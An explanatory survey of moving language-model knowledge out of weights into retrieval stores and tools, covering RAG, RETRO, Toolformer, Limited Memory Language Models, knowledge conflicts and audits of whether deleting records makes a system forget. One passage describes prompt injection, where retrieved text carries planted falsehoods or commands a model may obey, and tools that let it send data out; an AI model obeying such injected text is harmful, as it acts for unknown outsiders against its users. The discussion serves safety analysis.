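# Tool use and retrieval as substitutes for knowledge stored in model weights

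## What does it mean to keep knowledge outside a model's weights?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. A model can state many facts from its weights alone, and researchers call these its parametric knowledge. When it needs other facts, a model can also fetch them from an external store, meaning a database, document collection or search index outside the weights. Retrieval means finding passages in such a store and placing them in the model's input. A tool is any outside function that a model can call, such as a web search, a page fetch or a piece of code to run.

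Where knowledge is stored affects safety. An administrator can read a database entry, correct it, delete it or restrict who sees it, but has no comparable way to handle a fact in the weights. However, a model that reads outside text may read text written by people the administrator does not know or trust, and a model with tools can take actions. To weigh these risks against the benefits of outside storage, it helps to know how a fact gets into the weights and why it is hard to remove.

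### Facts in the weights

Training text is split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The text contains many sentences about Paris and France, so weights that predict "Paris" in the right places make fewer errors. The model can learn that Paris is the capital of France this way, without anyone entering the fact as a record.

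A model learns a fact through many small changes to its weights, so the fact has to be repeated in training. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that a model may learn a fact poorly if it appears fewer than a few hundred times. The same changes to the same weights also teach the model grammar and style, so language skill and factual knowledge become entangled.

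A model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers for every token. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the usual account is that early layers combine the parts of the name at its last token and later layers add information about Merkel stored in the weights. At the end of the prompt, the model then extracts the relevant attribute, "German".

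Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the layers that retrieve a fact. They ran a second prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English, and replaced the numbers from the Merkel prompt at chosen layers with those from the Gates prompt. If the model still answered "German", it had not needed those layers. In two models of about 8 billion weights each, most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them. Most facts also had at least one backup route, longer and deeper in the stack, so the model may still give the same answer when the usual route is blocked.

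How a model retrieves a fact from its weights also depends on the format of the question. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) searched for the components that a model needs to produce one fact in one format, such as the capital of France as an open question. When they switched those components off, the model did much worse on that fact in that format but nearly as well as before on the same fact in other formats, such as multiple choice or filling in a blank. They also tracked 230 facts through the training of a 7-billion-weight model. In nearly half of the cases they could test, the model produced a fact in one format but not in a second format that it could already handle. An edit that corrects the model's answer to an open question may therefore leave its multiple-choice answer unchanged.

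*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that causal tracing, a standard method for estimating which layer stores a fact, does not predict at which layer an edit to that fact will succeed.

Some knowledge in the weights can be accessed at a specific location. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) found single neurons that act as access points to a person or place. They located one for Barack Obama in the model Qwen2.5-7B. When they reversed and amplified its signal, the model lost most of its recall about Obama, while its recall about Donald Trump barely changed. The effect held for 131 of the 200 entities they tried and was weaker in the six other models. But the neuron gives access to everything the model holds about Obama, which makes it unsuitable for removing a single fact.

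### The context window

A model can draw on the text in front of it as well as on its weights. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* defines the context window as all the text a model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself, and compares it to a "working memory". The window has a maximum size, which an Anthropic tutorial puts at up to a million tokens for the company's current flagship Claude models, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

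The operator's instructions, the user's question, retrieved passages and the results of tool calls all share the model's context window. Reading them does not change the weights. Once text leaves the window, the model no longer has access to it unless it is added again.

### One question, three systems

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) uses "Who is the President of Peru?" as an example of a question whose answer goes out of date. The office passed from Pedro Pablo Kuczynski to Martín Vizcarra in March 2018.

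Suppose first that a model whose training text ends in 2017 is asked who the president of Peru is, and answers from memory. It writes "Kuczynski" because that is the most likely continuation, and there is no source document that a reader could open. The model will keep giving that name after Kuczynski's resignation in March 2018, until somebody trains it further or edits its weights. Researchers call a test closed-book when the model has to answer from memory, and open-book when the relevant text is in its input.

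Lewis and colleagues gave their model a store to read from, in a design they named retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. They cut a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018 into 21 million passages of about 100 words. One network turned every passage into a list of numbers, a second network did the same to the question, and a search program picked the passages whose numbers matched best. The system then joined each chosen passage to the question and handed the result to a language model that wrote the answer. In the simpler of their two versions the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* is roughly

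$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

where *z* runs over the few best passages. The first factor measures how well a passage fits the question, and the second how likely the answer is for a model that has just read that passage. An answer that several well-matched passages support comes out ahead. (Many later systems skip the sum and paste the best passages into the prompt together.) To update the system, Lewis and colleagues exchanged one index for another, December 2016 for December 2018, and left the weights alone.

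The third system is an agent, a model that calls tools repeatedly and chooses its next step from the results. Given the same question, it writes a search query. The software around the model sends the query to a search engine and puts the list of results into the context window. The model requests one of the pages, which is old and names Kuczynski. It then searches again with the current year in the query, opens a news report, and answers with a link. With RAG, the operator decides what goes into the store, whereas the agent reads whatever it finds on the web that day. Each search also gives an outside company information about the conversation.

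### From memory to lookup

Systems of this kind go back several years, and they differ in when they look things up. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, did it for every single word. Their nearest-neighbour language model keeps a list of contexts from a text collection, each with the word that followed it, finds the stored contexts most similar to the present one, and mixes their evidence with the forecast of an unchanged language model:

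$$p(y \mid x) = \lambda\, p_{\text{neighbours}}(y \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{model}}(y \mid x)$$

The number λ sets how much the system relies on the store. RAG, a year later, fetched whole passages and trained the search's question encoder together with the language model. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) built retrieval into the original training of a model called RETRO, which works through text in chunks of 64 tokens and consults passages similar to the previous chunk before it writes the next. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) let the model decide when to make a lookup. The researchers had a model insert trial calls to a search engine, a calculator and three other tools into ordinary text, kept the calls whose results made the following words easier to predict, and trained the model on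 the resulting text. They allowed at most one call per input so that the model could not get stuck calling tools forever, a limit that agents don't have.

In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, an earlier version of the 2026 paper, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) place such designs on a spectrum. Ordinary language models are at the fully parametric end, models that retrieve from a datastore are at the fully external end, and their own models, which learn to look up certain facts, are in between. They illustrate the division with a sentence about Napoleon's birth. It is common knowledge that he had a mother and was born somewhere on some date. This knowledge applies to every other person too, so it belongs in the weights. The date, the town of Ajaccio and his mother's name, Letizia, are specific to him and can go into a database. Some knowledge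 has to stay in the weights, because a model without any could not work out what to look up.

Knowledge can also be moved from an outside store back toward the weights. *From Lookups to Lessons (2026)* describes a method in which a model with retrieved evidence serves as teacher, and a separate component is trained to reproduce the effect of that evidence. Afterwards the system needs no lookup. This saves the space that stores take up and the time that searches take, and anyone who keeps knowledge outside the weights for safety will have the same reasons to move it back.

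A system can read a lot from outside and still store many facts in its weights. The nearest-neighbour model uses its external store for every word, but the weights of the underlying language model hold as much knowledge as they did without the store.

### The claims on each side

The safety case for external knowledge makes three claims, which can hold or fail separately.

One claimed benefit of keeping knowledge outside a model's weights is that people can inspect what an answer is based on. Lewis and colleagues note that their system's memory is plain text, which people can read and edit. Borgeaud and colleagues similarly argue that developers can investigate RETRO's outputs by reading the passages it retrieved, or by changing those passages and seeing what happens.

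Revocation means removing a piece of knowledge from a deployed system by deleting it from the store. Borgeaud and colleagues proposed this for private data and for text that turns out to cause toxic or biased output. They also acknowledged that a model with access to its whole training collection can copy private text directly, so retrieval makes the privacy problem worse until someone deletes that text.

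Gating means letting only some users, or some instances of a model, read a store. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain's customer service agent, which doesn't need to answer questions about prescription medicine or real estate law. If that knowledge were kept in a separate store, the chain could run its agent without it, and a pharmacy could still connect its own agent to the store.

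There are three objections to this. One is that retrieved text may be hostile. RAG as Lewis and colleagues built it joins the retrieved passage to the question, and in an ordinary prompt, too, the model receives retrieved text and instructions as one stream of tokens. A passage may contain a planted falsehood or a sentence phrased as a command. If the model follows the command, the passage is a prompt injection, which is text from an outside source that the model treats as an instruction. Even without an attacker, as Lewis and colleagues concede, any external source is unlikely to be entirely factual.

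Tools also widen a model's action surface, which is everything outside itself that the model can change or send data to. In the scheme of Schick and colleagues, a call is a short string of text, and its effect depends on the tool, which may be a document search or a Python script. A connection installed for looking things up can therefore also let the model change outside systems or send data to them.

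The remaining objection is that retrieval and tools make the model more capable, for harmful purposes as well as useful ones. Greater capability was the aim of much of the original research. Borgeaud and colleagues presented retrieval as a complement to building larger models. Schick and colleagues wanted to fix weaknesses that larger models would at best reduce, such as poor arithmetic and ignorance of recent events, and neither group set out to make a model that knows less.

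### Replacing knowledge and adding to it

A system replaces parametric knowledge when the facts in its store are absent from the model's weights, so the model cannot state them without the store. Most of the designs above instead add a store or tools to a model that keeps the knowledge in its weights. RAG starts from a fully trained language model, and RETRO can run with retrieval switched off. Schick and colleagues took a finished model, GPT-J, and trained it further on ordinary text with tool calls inserted, and they wanted it to keep all of its general ability. Zhao and colleagues, who contrast their work with RAG, try to replace parametric knowledge with models that look up facts that training discouraged them from memorising.

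The safety case mostly depends on the store replacing knowledge in the weights, not duplicating it. If the weights also hold Vizcarra's name, the model can still give it after an administrator deletes every passage about him from the store. A user without permission to read the store can likewise ask the model to answer from memory. Duplication interferes less with inspection, since a reader can still check whether a passage supports the answer, but the model may not have taken the answer from that passage.

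Some knowledge stays outside a model's weights without any special training. A company's internal files, or an event from last week, were never in the training text, and an ordinary model with retrieval has access to them only while they are in its context window. The claims about revocation and gating are most plausible for this kind of knowledge and least plausible for what the model has already learned from public text, which includes much of the hazardous knowledge that people would most like to withdraw.

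The objections depend in different ways on whether a store replaces the knowledge in the weights or adds to it. Hostile text reaches a model through its store whatever the weights contain, and a tool that can take actions can do so in either design. The difference favours replacement only on capability, because a store that replaces knowledge makes up for what the weights have lost, while a model that keeps its knowledge and gains a search engine has both.

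## Can a model learn to look facts up instead of memorising them?

Zhao and colleagues built models that look facts up in a database, which they call Limited Memory Language Models (LMLMs). These models learn from encyclopedia text in which another model has marked the facts, and the training program skips the marked facts when it adjusts the weights. This works well for simple facts and small models. With access to its database, an LMLM with 382 million weights writes biographies almost as accurately as Meta's LLaMA2-7B, which has about 7 billion. It is much less certain that the method extends to larger models or to knowledge that doesn't fit in a database entry.

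### How the training works

Zhao and colleagues define a fact as a triple of the form (entity, relation) → value. For example, the sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769" contains (Napoleon, Birth Date) → August 15, 1769. They chose this format because such facts are easy to extract and check, and hard to store in weights.

Their training text was about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, too much to mark by hand, so they had OpenAI's GPT-4o mark a small sample. GPT-4o could read each whole passage before marking it, so some of its lookups relied on information that came later in the text. An LMLM writes from left to right and could not produce those queries. To remove them, the researchers briefly trained a smaller model on the sample and discarded the 10% of lookups it predicted worst. They then trained another small model on the cleaned sample and used it to mark the whole corpus. This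 produced the database, which holds 54.6 million triples covering 9.5 million entities.

In the marked text, a lookup comes just before each fact. The Napoleon sentence turns into this sequence:

| Piece of text, in order | What it is | Does the model train on predicting it? |
|---|---|---|
| Napoleon was born on | original text | yes |
| a marker that opens a lookup | the decision to look something up | yes |
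| Napoleon | entity | yes |
| a separating marker | punctuation of the query | yes |
| Birth Date | relation | yes |
| a marker that requests the value | end of the query | yes |
| August 15, 1769 | value from the database | no |
| a closing marker | inserted by the software | no |
| August 15, 1769. | original text | yes |

The quantity that training reduces, called the loss, is the usual one with a switch added:

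$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here *θ* stands for the weights and *x*<sub>t</sub> for the token at position *t*. The switch *m*<sub>t</sub> is 0 for the returned value and the closing marker, and 1 everywhere else. A wrong guess about the returned date therefore does not change the weights.

The model does train on the date in the original sentence, as the last row of the table shows. But the same date is already in the context window, a few tokens back, and the model can predict it almost perfectly by copying it, so training puts little pressure on the model to memorise it. A standard model that reaches "Napoleon was born on" has nothing to copy from. Zhao and colleagues tested this with facts about invented authors, which the model could not have learned in earlier training. Under ordinary training the model soon learned to predict the facts, but under the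 masked loss its predictions of them stayed poor.

A trained LMLM writes ordinary text until it generates the opening marker, followed by an entity and a relation. The software then finds the closest stored triple by comparing lists of numbers, as RAG does with passages. The match is deliberately loose, so a query for "Napoleon, Birthday" can find the entry for "Napoleon, Birth Date". If no triple has a similarity score of at least 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match, the software inserts "unknown".

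Loose matching also causes errors. In a sample biography of the Japanese footballer Ko Itakura, the model queried the database for the year he joined his club. The database returned the club's name, "Kawasaki Frontale", instead. The model still wrote "2013", so the year came from its weights or was a guess. Anyone who compares the lookup with the sentence can see that the year is unsupported. Of 50 lookups the researchers inspected by hand, 64 percent matched exactly. The largest group of failures, 18 percent, came from test sentences with too little context for a good query, and in another 10 percent the database had no such entry.

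### How accurate the models are

Zhao and colleagues trained four LMLMs, with 124 to 382 million weights, and matched each with a standard model trained on the same text without lookups. They first compared perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The LMLMs' perplexity was 1.98 lower on average. The test favoured them somewhat, because it fixed where they made lookups and left the text of their queries out of the score. When the researchers included the queries, the LMLMs still had lower perplexity at every size.

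Three more tests measured factual accuracy. FactScore splits the biographies a model writes into single claims and measures the share that a trusted source supports. In T-REx, the model completes a statement such as "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian", where the right word is "actor". The PopQA questions used here are about obscure entities, with fewer than 100 Wikipedia page views a month. All scores are percentages.

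| Model | Weights | FactScore | T-REx | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, same text | 382 million | 14.0 | 52.0 | 22.7 |
| LMLM | 382 million | 31.9 | 58.1 | 50.8 |
| LLaMA2-7B | about 7 billion | 34.0 | 60.5 | 29.2 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 | 355 million | 15.2 | 28.4 | 19.1 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 with ordinary retrieval | 355 million | 20.1 | 75.8 | 37.5 |
| LMLM built on the GPT-2 design | 355 million | 23.9 | 58.7 | 52.0 |

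The comparison between the first two rows is the best controlled, because only the lookups differ. The comparison with LLaMA2-7B is less controlled, because that model learned from a broad range of text, whereas the LMLM's training text and database both come from Wikipedia, as do most of the facts in the tests. The researchers also made lookups more likely by raising the probability of the lookup markers when the LMLMs wrote biographies, and on T-REx they forced a lookup at the missing word.

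The LMLM beats ordinary retrieval on two tests but loses on T-REx by 17 points. The T-REx statements come from Wikipedia word for word, so a search of Wikipedia often finds the exact sentence containing the answer. The retrieval system may have lost the other two tests because GPT-2 makes poor use of the passages it retrieves. Given passages about the South Korean actor Kang Ji-hwan, it used none of them and produced rambling text about "characters with complex emotions". A newer model with a billion weights, trained to follow instructions, used the same passages to write a recognisable biography. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how an LMLM would do against retrieval with a capable model.

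Zhao and colleagues also switched the database off. The largest LMLM's FactScore fell to 12.8 and its T-REx score to 38.5, both below the standard model's. The T-REx result is more informative, because the standard models had memorised so little about the people in the FactScore biographies that an LMLM could hardly fall far below them. Without their databases, the two smaller LMLMs, with 124 and 176 million weights, even scored slightly above the standard models on FactScore. A T-REx score of 38.5 also means that the largest LMLM still completes many statements correctly without the database. It can guess some of them from the sentence, since an Indian born in 1968 with a Wikipedia article may well be an actor. It must have memorised others, and the researchers acknowledge that some knowledge stays in the weights.

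Some facts are more worth moving out of the weights than others. To rank them, the researchers measured how much a lookup improved the prediction of each one. A lookup made almost no difference for the fact that Kagoshima District, Kagoshima, is in Kagoshima Prefecture, but it helped a lot with the fact that Donald Menzel supervised the thesis of the astronomer Elsa van Dien. They then trained models with 176 million weights and moved out different shares of the facts, starting with those a lookup helped most. Moving out half of the facts raised FactScore from 10.1 to 26.1, and moving out all of them raised it to 30.6. No results got worse as the share grew, at least for facts that fit in a triple.

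All this takes extra computing power. Marking the corpus took about 1.5 times as much computation as training a standard model of 382 million weights, although it has to happen only once. Training the LMLM took 1.7 times as much computation as training the standard model, and the LMLM takes 2.2 times as long to write each token.

### Queries without words

An LMLM has to fit every fact into a triple and word every query to resemble an entry. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) removes both restrictions. A stored fact can be any short stretch of text, such as "author of contemporary fiction". The model generates a single marker instead of a written query, and the software searches with the list of numbers that the model's last layer holds at that point, which reflects everything in the text so far.

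The model has to learn to make these numbers useful for searching. For every marked fact, the researchers generated a question that the fact answers. During training, the numbers *f* at the fact's position in the document should resemble the numbers *q* that the same model computes for the matching question, and differ from those for other questions. In one direction, the extra term in the loss is

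$$\ell = -\log \frac{\exp(f \cdot q/\tau)}{\sum_{k} \exp(f \cdot q_k/\tau)}$$

where the sum runs over all questions in the current batch of training text and τ is a constant. A second term does the same from the question to the fact. The rest of the training is as before, with the facts themselves left out of the loss.

The change helps much more with answering questions than with completing statements. Feldman and colleagues trained both designs on Wikipedia, with 360 million weights each. They rebuilt the original LMLM with better-marked data, so its scores differ from those in the table above. Co-LMLM scored 46.5 on PopQA, against 26.6 for the rebuilt LMLM, and 34.2 on FactScore, against 22.9. Both scored 47.4 on T-REx. To isolate the effect of the wordless query, the researchers also trained a variant that wrote its questions in plain English. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, this variant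 scored 15.4, while Co-LMLM, trained on the same marked text, scored 36.9. Co-LMLM also formed a query in about 2 milliseconds, against 29 for the variant.

The best Co-LMLM scored 21.7 percent on SimpleQA Verified, a set of deliberately hard factual questions. That is about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and above Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the result is less dramatic than it sounds. The benchmark is meant to measure knowledge stored in a model's weights, and Co-LMLM could consult about 240 million stored facts.

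Ordinary retrieval is still competitive with Co-LMLM. Feldman and colleagues gave four Wikipedia passages per question to a standard model trained on the same data as Co-LMLM. This model scored higher than Co-LMLM on TriviaQA (42.5 to 36.9) and T-REx (86.4 to 54.5), but lower on PopQA (33.9 to 50.6) and SimpleQA (15.3 to 21.7). Co-LMLM with the same passages did better than either system alone on three of the tests and matched ordinary retrieval on T-REx, so an operator who wants accuracy would probably use both.

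Co-LMLM's lookups are harder to oversee than an LMLM's because its queries are lists of numbers that nobody can read. With an LMLM, a person can read the query and see that the model looked up Itakura's joining year and got a club. Co-LMLM still shows the retrieved text, and each entry leads to a source document.

### Would it work in a large model?

The largest models in both papers' main experiments have fewer than 400 million weights, far fewer than the models companies deploy. Zhao and colleagues say that at this size they cannot properly test whether a model still reasons and follows instructions well when its facts are stored outside its weights. Their largest LMLM averaged 37.8 on five tests of language understanding and its standard counterpart averaged 37.7, but random guessing would score 30.7, so neither model had much ability to lose. When Feldman and colleagues also trained models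 on 90 billion tokens of educational web pages, Co-LMLM averaged 55.1 and the standard model 55.0, which is better evidence that moving facts out of the weights does no harm.

More training text also makes a model more likely to memorise facts it was meant to look up. In a check of 25 Wikipedia articles, Feldman and colleagues' marking system missed 19 of 723 facts, or 2.6 percent. The model trains on a missed fact as it would on any other text. If the misses are random, a fact must appear several thousand times for the system to miss it the few hundred times that reliable memorisation seems to take. The model would therefore memorise very famous facts but not obscure ones. A larger model may need fewer repetitions, but nobody has yet trained one this way to find out.

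There is a theoretical reason to expect lookup to gain ground as the number of facts grows. Suppose a model has *N* weights and each takes up *b* bits. The weights can then be in at most 2<sup>bN</sup> different states. If the model is to memorise *K* unrelated facts, each with *V* equally likely values, it needs a different state for each of the *V*<sup>K</sup> possible sets of facts, and so

$$K \le \frac{bN}{\log_2 V}$$

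Beyond that limit, storing twice as many facts takes twice as many weights. A model that looks facts up only has to learn how to request a fact and copy the answer, and that procedure stays the same however many facts there are.

*T1* (2025) proves a result of this kind for a model that checks whether *a* + *b* = *c*. Without a tool, a nearly optimal learner has to store an amount of information about its training data that grows at least in proportion to *M*³, where *M* sets the size of the table of sums. With a tool that checks the sum, the amount is zero. Addition is a slightly odd example because it follows a rule, so a model that has learned to carry digits needs no table. The limit applies in full to facts like Napoleon's birthday, which no rule can derive from his name.

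This limit on space probably did not hold back the standard models in the experiments, however. The 54.6 million triples have 16.2 million different values. Picking one value takes about 24 bits, so the triples need at most 1.3 billion bits, not counting the names themselves. At 16 bits per weight, 382 million weights hold 6.1 billion bits. There was room for the facts, yet the standard model got only 14 percent of its biographical claims right. Training went through the text eight times, so a fact stated once in the text came up only eight times, far short of a few hundred. A lookup avoids both the limit on space and the need for repetition, and at this scale the repetition seems to matter more.

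A bigger database could make the right entry harder to find. Feldman and colleagues enlarged theirs from 240 million to 2.2 billion entries and tested it on articles for which the smaller one was already enough. Perplexity rose only slightly, though they had to heavily compress the numbers stored for each entry to fit them in memory.

### Facts and skills

A database entry works best for a short fact that stands alone, but much of what a model learns isn't like that. An explanation of why Napoleon's army collapsed in Russia involves causes and judgements about how much each one mattered, and splitting it into triples would lose the connections between them. Zhao and colleagues considered storing questions with free-form answers instead, but worried that the marking model would invent facts. Co-LMLM's entries are more flexible, but each is still the shortest stretch of text that answers one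 question.

*Factored Agents* (2025), a study of how models learn to use tools, notes that the solutions to mathematics questions are too numerous to list and store. If someone can write down the exact procedure for finding them, a program can carry it out, and the model does not need to store it in its weights. A calculator, for example, can replace a table of sums. The model still has to recognise that a problem calls for addition and identify which numbers to add. A model that kept only such general abilities in its weights would resemble what the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calls a "cognitive core".

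Stored records of experience can partly replace a skill learned in training. *Externalise the Memory* (2026) compared two ways of giving past experience to an embodied agent, one that moves and acts in its surroundings. The agent succeeded in 49 of 100 trials when it could retrieve its experience from an external store, and in 26 when the researchers trained the experience into its weights. This is good evidence that a model can use stored examples of how to do something, and may even use them better than memorised ones. But the agent still relied on its weights to read an old episode and adapt it to the task at hand.

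Recalling a memorised fact is partly a skill. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), two models were trained identically on a set of facts and learned them equally well in the training wording. When asked for the same facts as a list, which neither had practised, one model got none right and the other got 97.7 percent right. A model that looks facts up needs a similar skill, because it has to turn a request in any wording into a query that finds the right entry.

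To decide what to look up, a model draws on background knowledge in its weights. For example, finding the birthplace of Napoleon's mother takes two lookups, and the model has to find her name first. Zhao and colleagues taught a model to chain lookups in this way with 5,334 training examples. It then used that method, now stored in its weights, to answer about 70 percent of 1,000 new questions correctly from a database of altered facts.

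Feldman and colleagues examined 100 of Co-LMLM's answers on PopQA and found 45 wrong, mostly because of failed or missing lookups. In 32 of these the search returned the wrong text, and in one the model had the right text but didn't use it. In the other 12, the model never looked up what it needed. For example, when asked for the screenwriter of the silent film *Mary's Ankle*, it looked up the year, the genre and the director but not the screenwriter, although the database had the answer. Forcing a lookup before every answer fixed 101 errors across the full PopQA set but made 63 correct answers wrong.

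The division between facts and skills also limits what an administrator could control. A database of triples can hold a chemical's boiling point, but planning a series of reactions is a skill, and both LMLM and Co-LMLM leave it in the weights.

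## Does deleting a record make the system forget?

Deleting a record works well when it was the system's only source for a fact, but often the system has another. The model may have learned the fact in training, though the LMLMs that Zhao and colleagues trained to look facts up largely avoid this problem, at least for small models and simple facts. In any external store, another entry may also contain the same fact in different words.

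### When the weights hold the fact too

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) illustrates outdated knowledge with football. Argentina's men won the World Cup in 2022 and lost the 2026 final to Spain. Suppose a model's training text ends in 2025 and its store holds a report of the 2026 final. When a user asks who the world champions are, the model uses the report to answer "Spain". If an administrator deletes the report, its answer reverts to "Argentina".

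A model may answer from its weights even when a document in its context window contradicts them. Researchers call this disagreement a knowledge conflict. Fouilhé and colleagues created such conflicts in 31 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) with up to 32 billion weights each. They gave each model a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital. Across six kinds of fact, the models gave the memorised answer 24 percent of the time on average, and larger models tended to do so more often. The figure was 58 percent for official languages but 7 percent for company founders. Some of the low figures reflect missing knowledge, since many of the smaller models could not name a book's author even without a false statement.

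Replacing the question with a sentence to complete, "Of course, the capital of Poland is", also changed the share of memorised answers from the model Qwen3-14B by up to 95 percentage points. A fluent passage supporting the false claim made all 31 models more likely to accept it.

Commercial models seem to follow a retrieved document more consistently. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 questions and put a sentence with a wrong answer before each one. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted the wrong answer about 98 to 99 percent of the time. When GPT-5.5 and Claude gave an answer before seeing the sentence, the rate fell to about 85 percent. Telling the models to use their own knowledge reduced the rate to between 6 and 71 percent, depending on the model.

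Correcting a fact is easier than removing it, because a corrected entry enters the context window and usually overrides the version stored in the model's weights. After a deletion, nothing in the window contradicts that version.

*Models Designed to Forget* (2026) reports a similar problem with image classifiers. The researchers trained a classifier on skin images in the ordinary way, together with an editable memory of labelled examples. After they deleted examples from the memory, the system still showed clear signs of having been trained on them.

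### Keeping the facts out of training

Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) made an early case for removable datastores in *SILO Language Models*. They kept legally risky text, such as copyrighted books, out of training and put it in a datastore that the model reads only at inference time. The operator can then remove a book at the copyright owner's request. Zhao and colleagues cite SILO as evidence that a model with good retrieval can predict text competitively without training on certain sources. However, a fact from a copyrighted book may also appear in text that the model did train on, so deleting the book removes its wording more reliably than its facts.

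LMLMs apply the same idea to single facts. Zhao and colleagues used TOFU, a 2024 benchmark by Maini, Feng and colleagues, to test whether these models could forget. TOFU has 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. The aim is to make a model forget some of the authors and end up indistinguishable from a model that never trained on them. A statistical test compares the two models and gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the models behaved alike. A p-value above 0.05 counts as successful forgetting.

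The researchers tested an LMLM with a billion weights. To remove ten authors, or 5 percent of the data, they deleted the matching database entries and did no further training. The LMLM passed the forgetting test and performed as well as before on the remaining authors, real authors and general world facts. NPO, a leading method that trains a model away from unwanted answers, made the model somewhat worse at other questions. Other training methods either failed to make the model forget or harmed its performance much more.

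TOFU is an easy case for a removable store because its invented authors appear nowhere else in the training text. A p-value above 0.05 means only that the test found no clear difference. If the model still answers a few questions correctly after the deletion, one p-value for the whole set is not enough to determine whether those answers came from the weights or from other database entries.

### An audit of single facts

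Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, traced the surviving answers fact by fact. They used the released LMLM with 382 million weights and asked each question under three conditions:

- FULL: the fact is in the database and the model can search it.
- DEL-ON: the fact is gone, but the model can still search the rest of the database.
- DEL-OFF: the fact is gone and the model cannot search at all.

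Let *f* be a fact with the correct answer *o*, and let *Y*(*f*, *c*) be the model's answer under condition *c*. Parametric leakage, meaning that the model can still state the fact from its weights, is

$$L(f) = \mathbb{I}[\,Y(f, \text{DEL-OFF}) = o\,]$$

where the symbol 𝕀 equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Retrieval-mediated correctness, meaning that the model needs the remaining database to get the answer right, is

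$$R(f) = \mathbb{I}[\,Y(f, \text{DEL-ON}) = o \ \text{ and } \ Y(f, \text{DEL-OFF}) \neq o\,]$$

For example, the database contains the fact (United States, Capital) → Washington, D.C. and the related entry (Government of United States, Seat of Government) → Washington, D.C. Under FULL, the search finds the entry for the capital and the model answers correctly. For DEL-ON, the researchers delete that entry and any copies under other names, such as "USA". The search then finds the entry for the seat of government, so the model still answers "Washington, D.C." Under DEL-OFF, the model has only its weights. If it now answers incorrectly, *L*(*f*) is 0 and *R*(*f*) is 1, which means the model was getting the fact from the remaining database entry. If it still answers correctly, *L*(*f*) is 1 and *R*(*f*) is 0, which means the weights hold the fact.

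Raeesi and Roed did this for 2,038 facts and worded each question in six ways, which makes 12,228 deletions. They took 100 facts from Zhao and colleagues' released database. They built twelve small databases for the rest, with four versions each for countries, politicians and sports. The table gives the share of correct answers before deletion and the residual, which is the average of *L*(*f*) + *R*(*f*) after deletion.

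| Database | What it contains | Correct before deletion | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | Zhao and colleagues' facts | about 46% | 0.7% |
| Base | one plain entry per fact | about 33% | 3.7% |
| Alias | facts under alternative names only | about 33% | 6.2% |
| Collision | similar entries with different answers | about 46% | 7.2% |
| Noise | other entries with the same answer | about 33% | 13.6% |

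Across all databases, parametric leakage was 0.11 percent, or 14 answers out of 12,228. Nearly all the surviving answers came from the database. The released database's 0.7 percent is also very low, but it amounts to 4 correct answers out of 600.

The 0.11 percent leakage figure may understate what the weights hold, because the audit counted only exact matches and excluded correct names inside longer phrases. In one test on countries, the model gave no exact matches without the database, yet its answers contained on average 18 percent of the words in the correct ones. The largest LMLM also completed many T-REx statements without its database, on a test that accepts the right word anywhere in the first five.

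Accuracy before deletion also matters, because deleting a fact the model already failed to state cannot show forgetting. This applied to many deletions, since the model answered only about 33 to 46 percent of questions correctly with the database intact. On the Noise database for politicians, it got essentially nothing right before deletion, and excluding that database raises the residual for Noise from 13.6 to about 21 percent. On the Noise database for countries, between 23 and 46 percent of answers survived deletion, depending on the wording of the question.

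### Why neighbouring entries give the answer away

An LMLM's search matches loosely, so after a deletion it returns the nearest remaining entry. The model then repeats the deleted fact if that entry has the same answer, and may make an error if the answer is different. For example, when the Collision database lacked the entry for the US capital, the search found (United States, Largest City) → New York City, and the model gave New York City as the capital.

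The audit's settings made such substitutions more likely. When no entry reached the usual similarity cutoff, Raeesi and Roed had the software return the closest entry instead of "unknown". A strict cutoff would probably reduce the residual, but it could block useful lookups with unusual wording. They did not test other cutoffs.

They also counted how often the model answered correctly when none of the entries it retrieved was equivalent to the deleted one. This rate matched *R*(*f*) almost exactly, which mostly follows from the definitions. If the deletion was complete and the weights don't hold the fact, any correct answer under DEL-ON must have come without an equivalent entry. The match therefore confirms that the deletions were complete, but it adds little evidence that neighbouring entries were responsible. The better evidence for that is that the residual was largest in the database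 with the most entries leading to the same answer.

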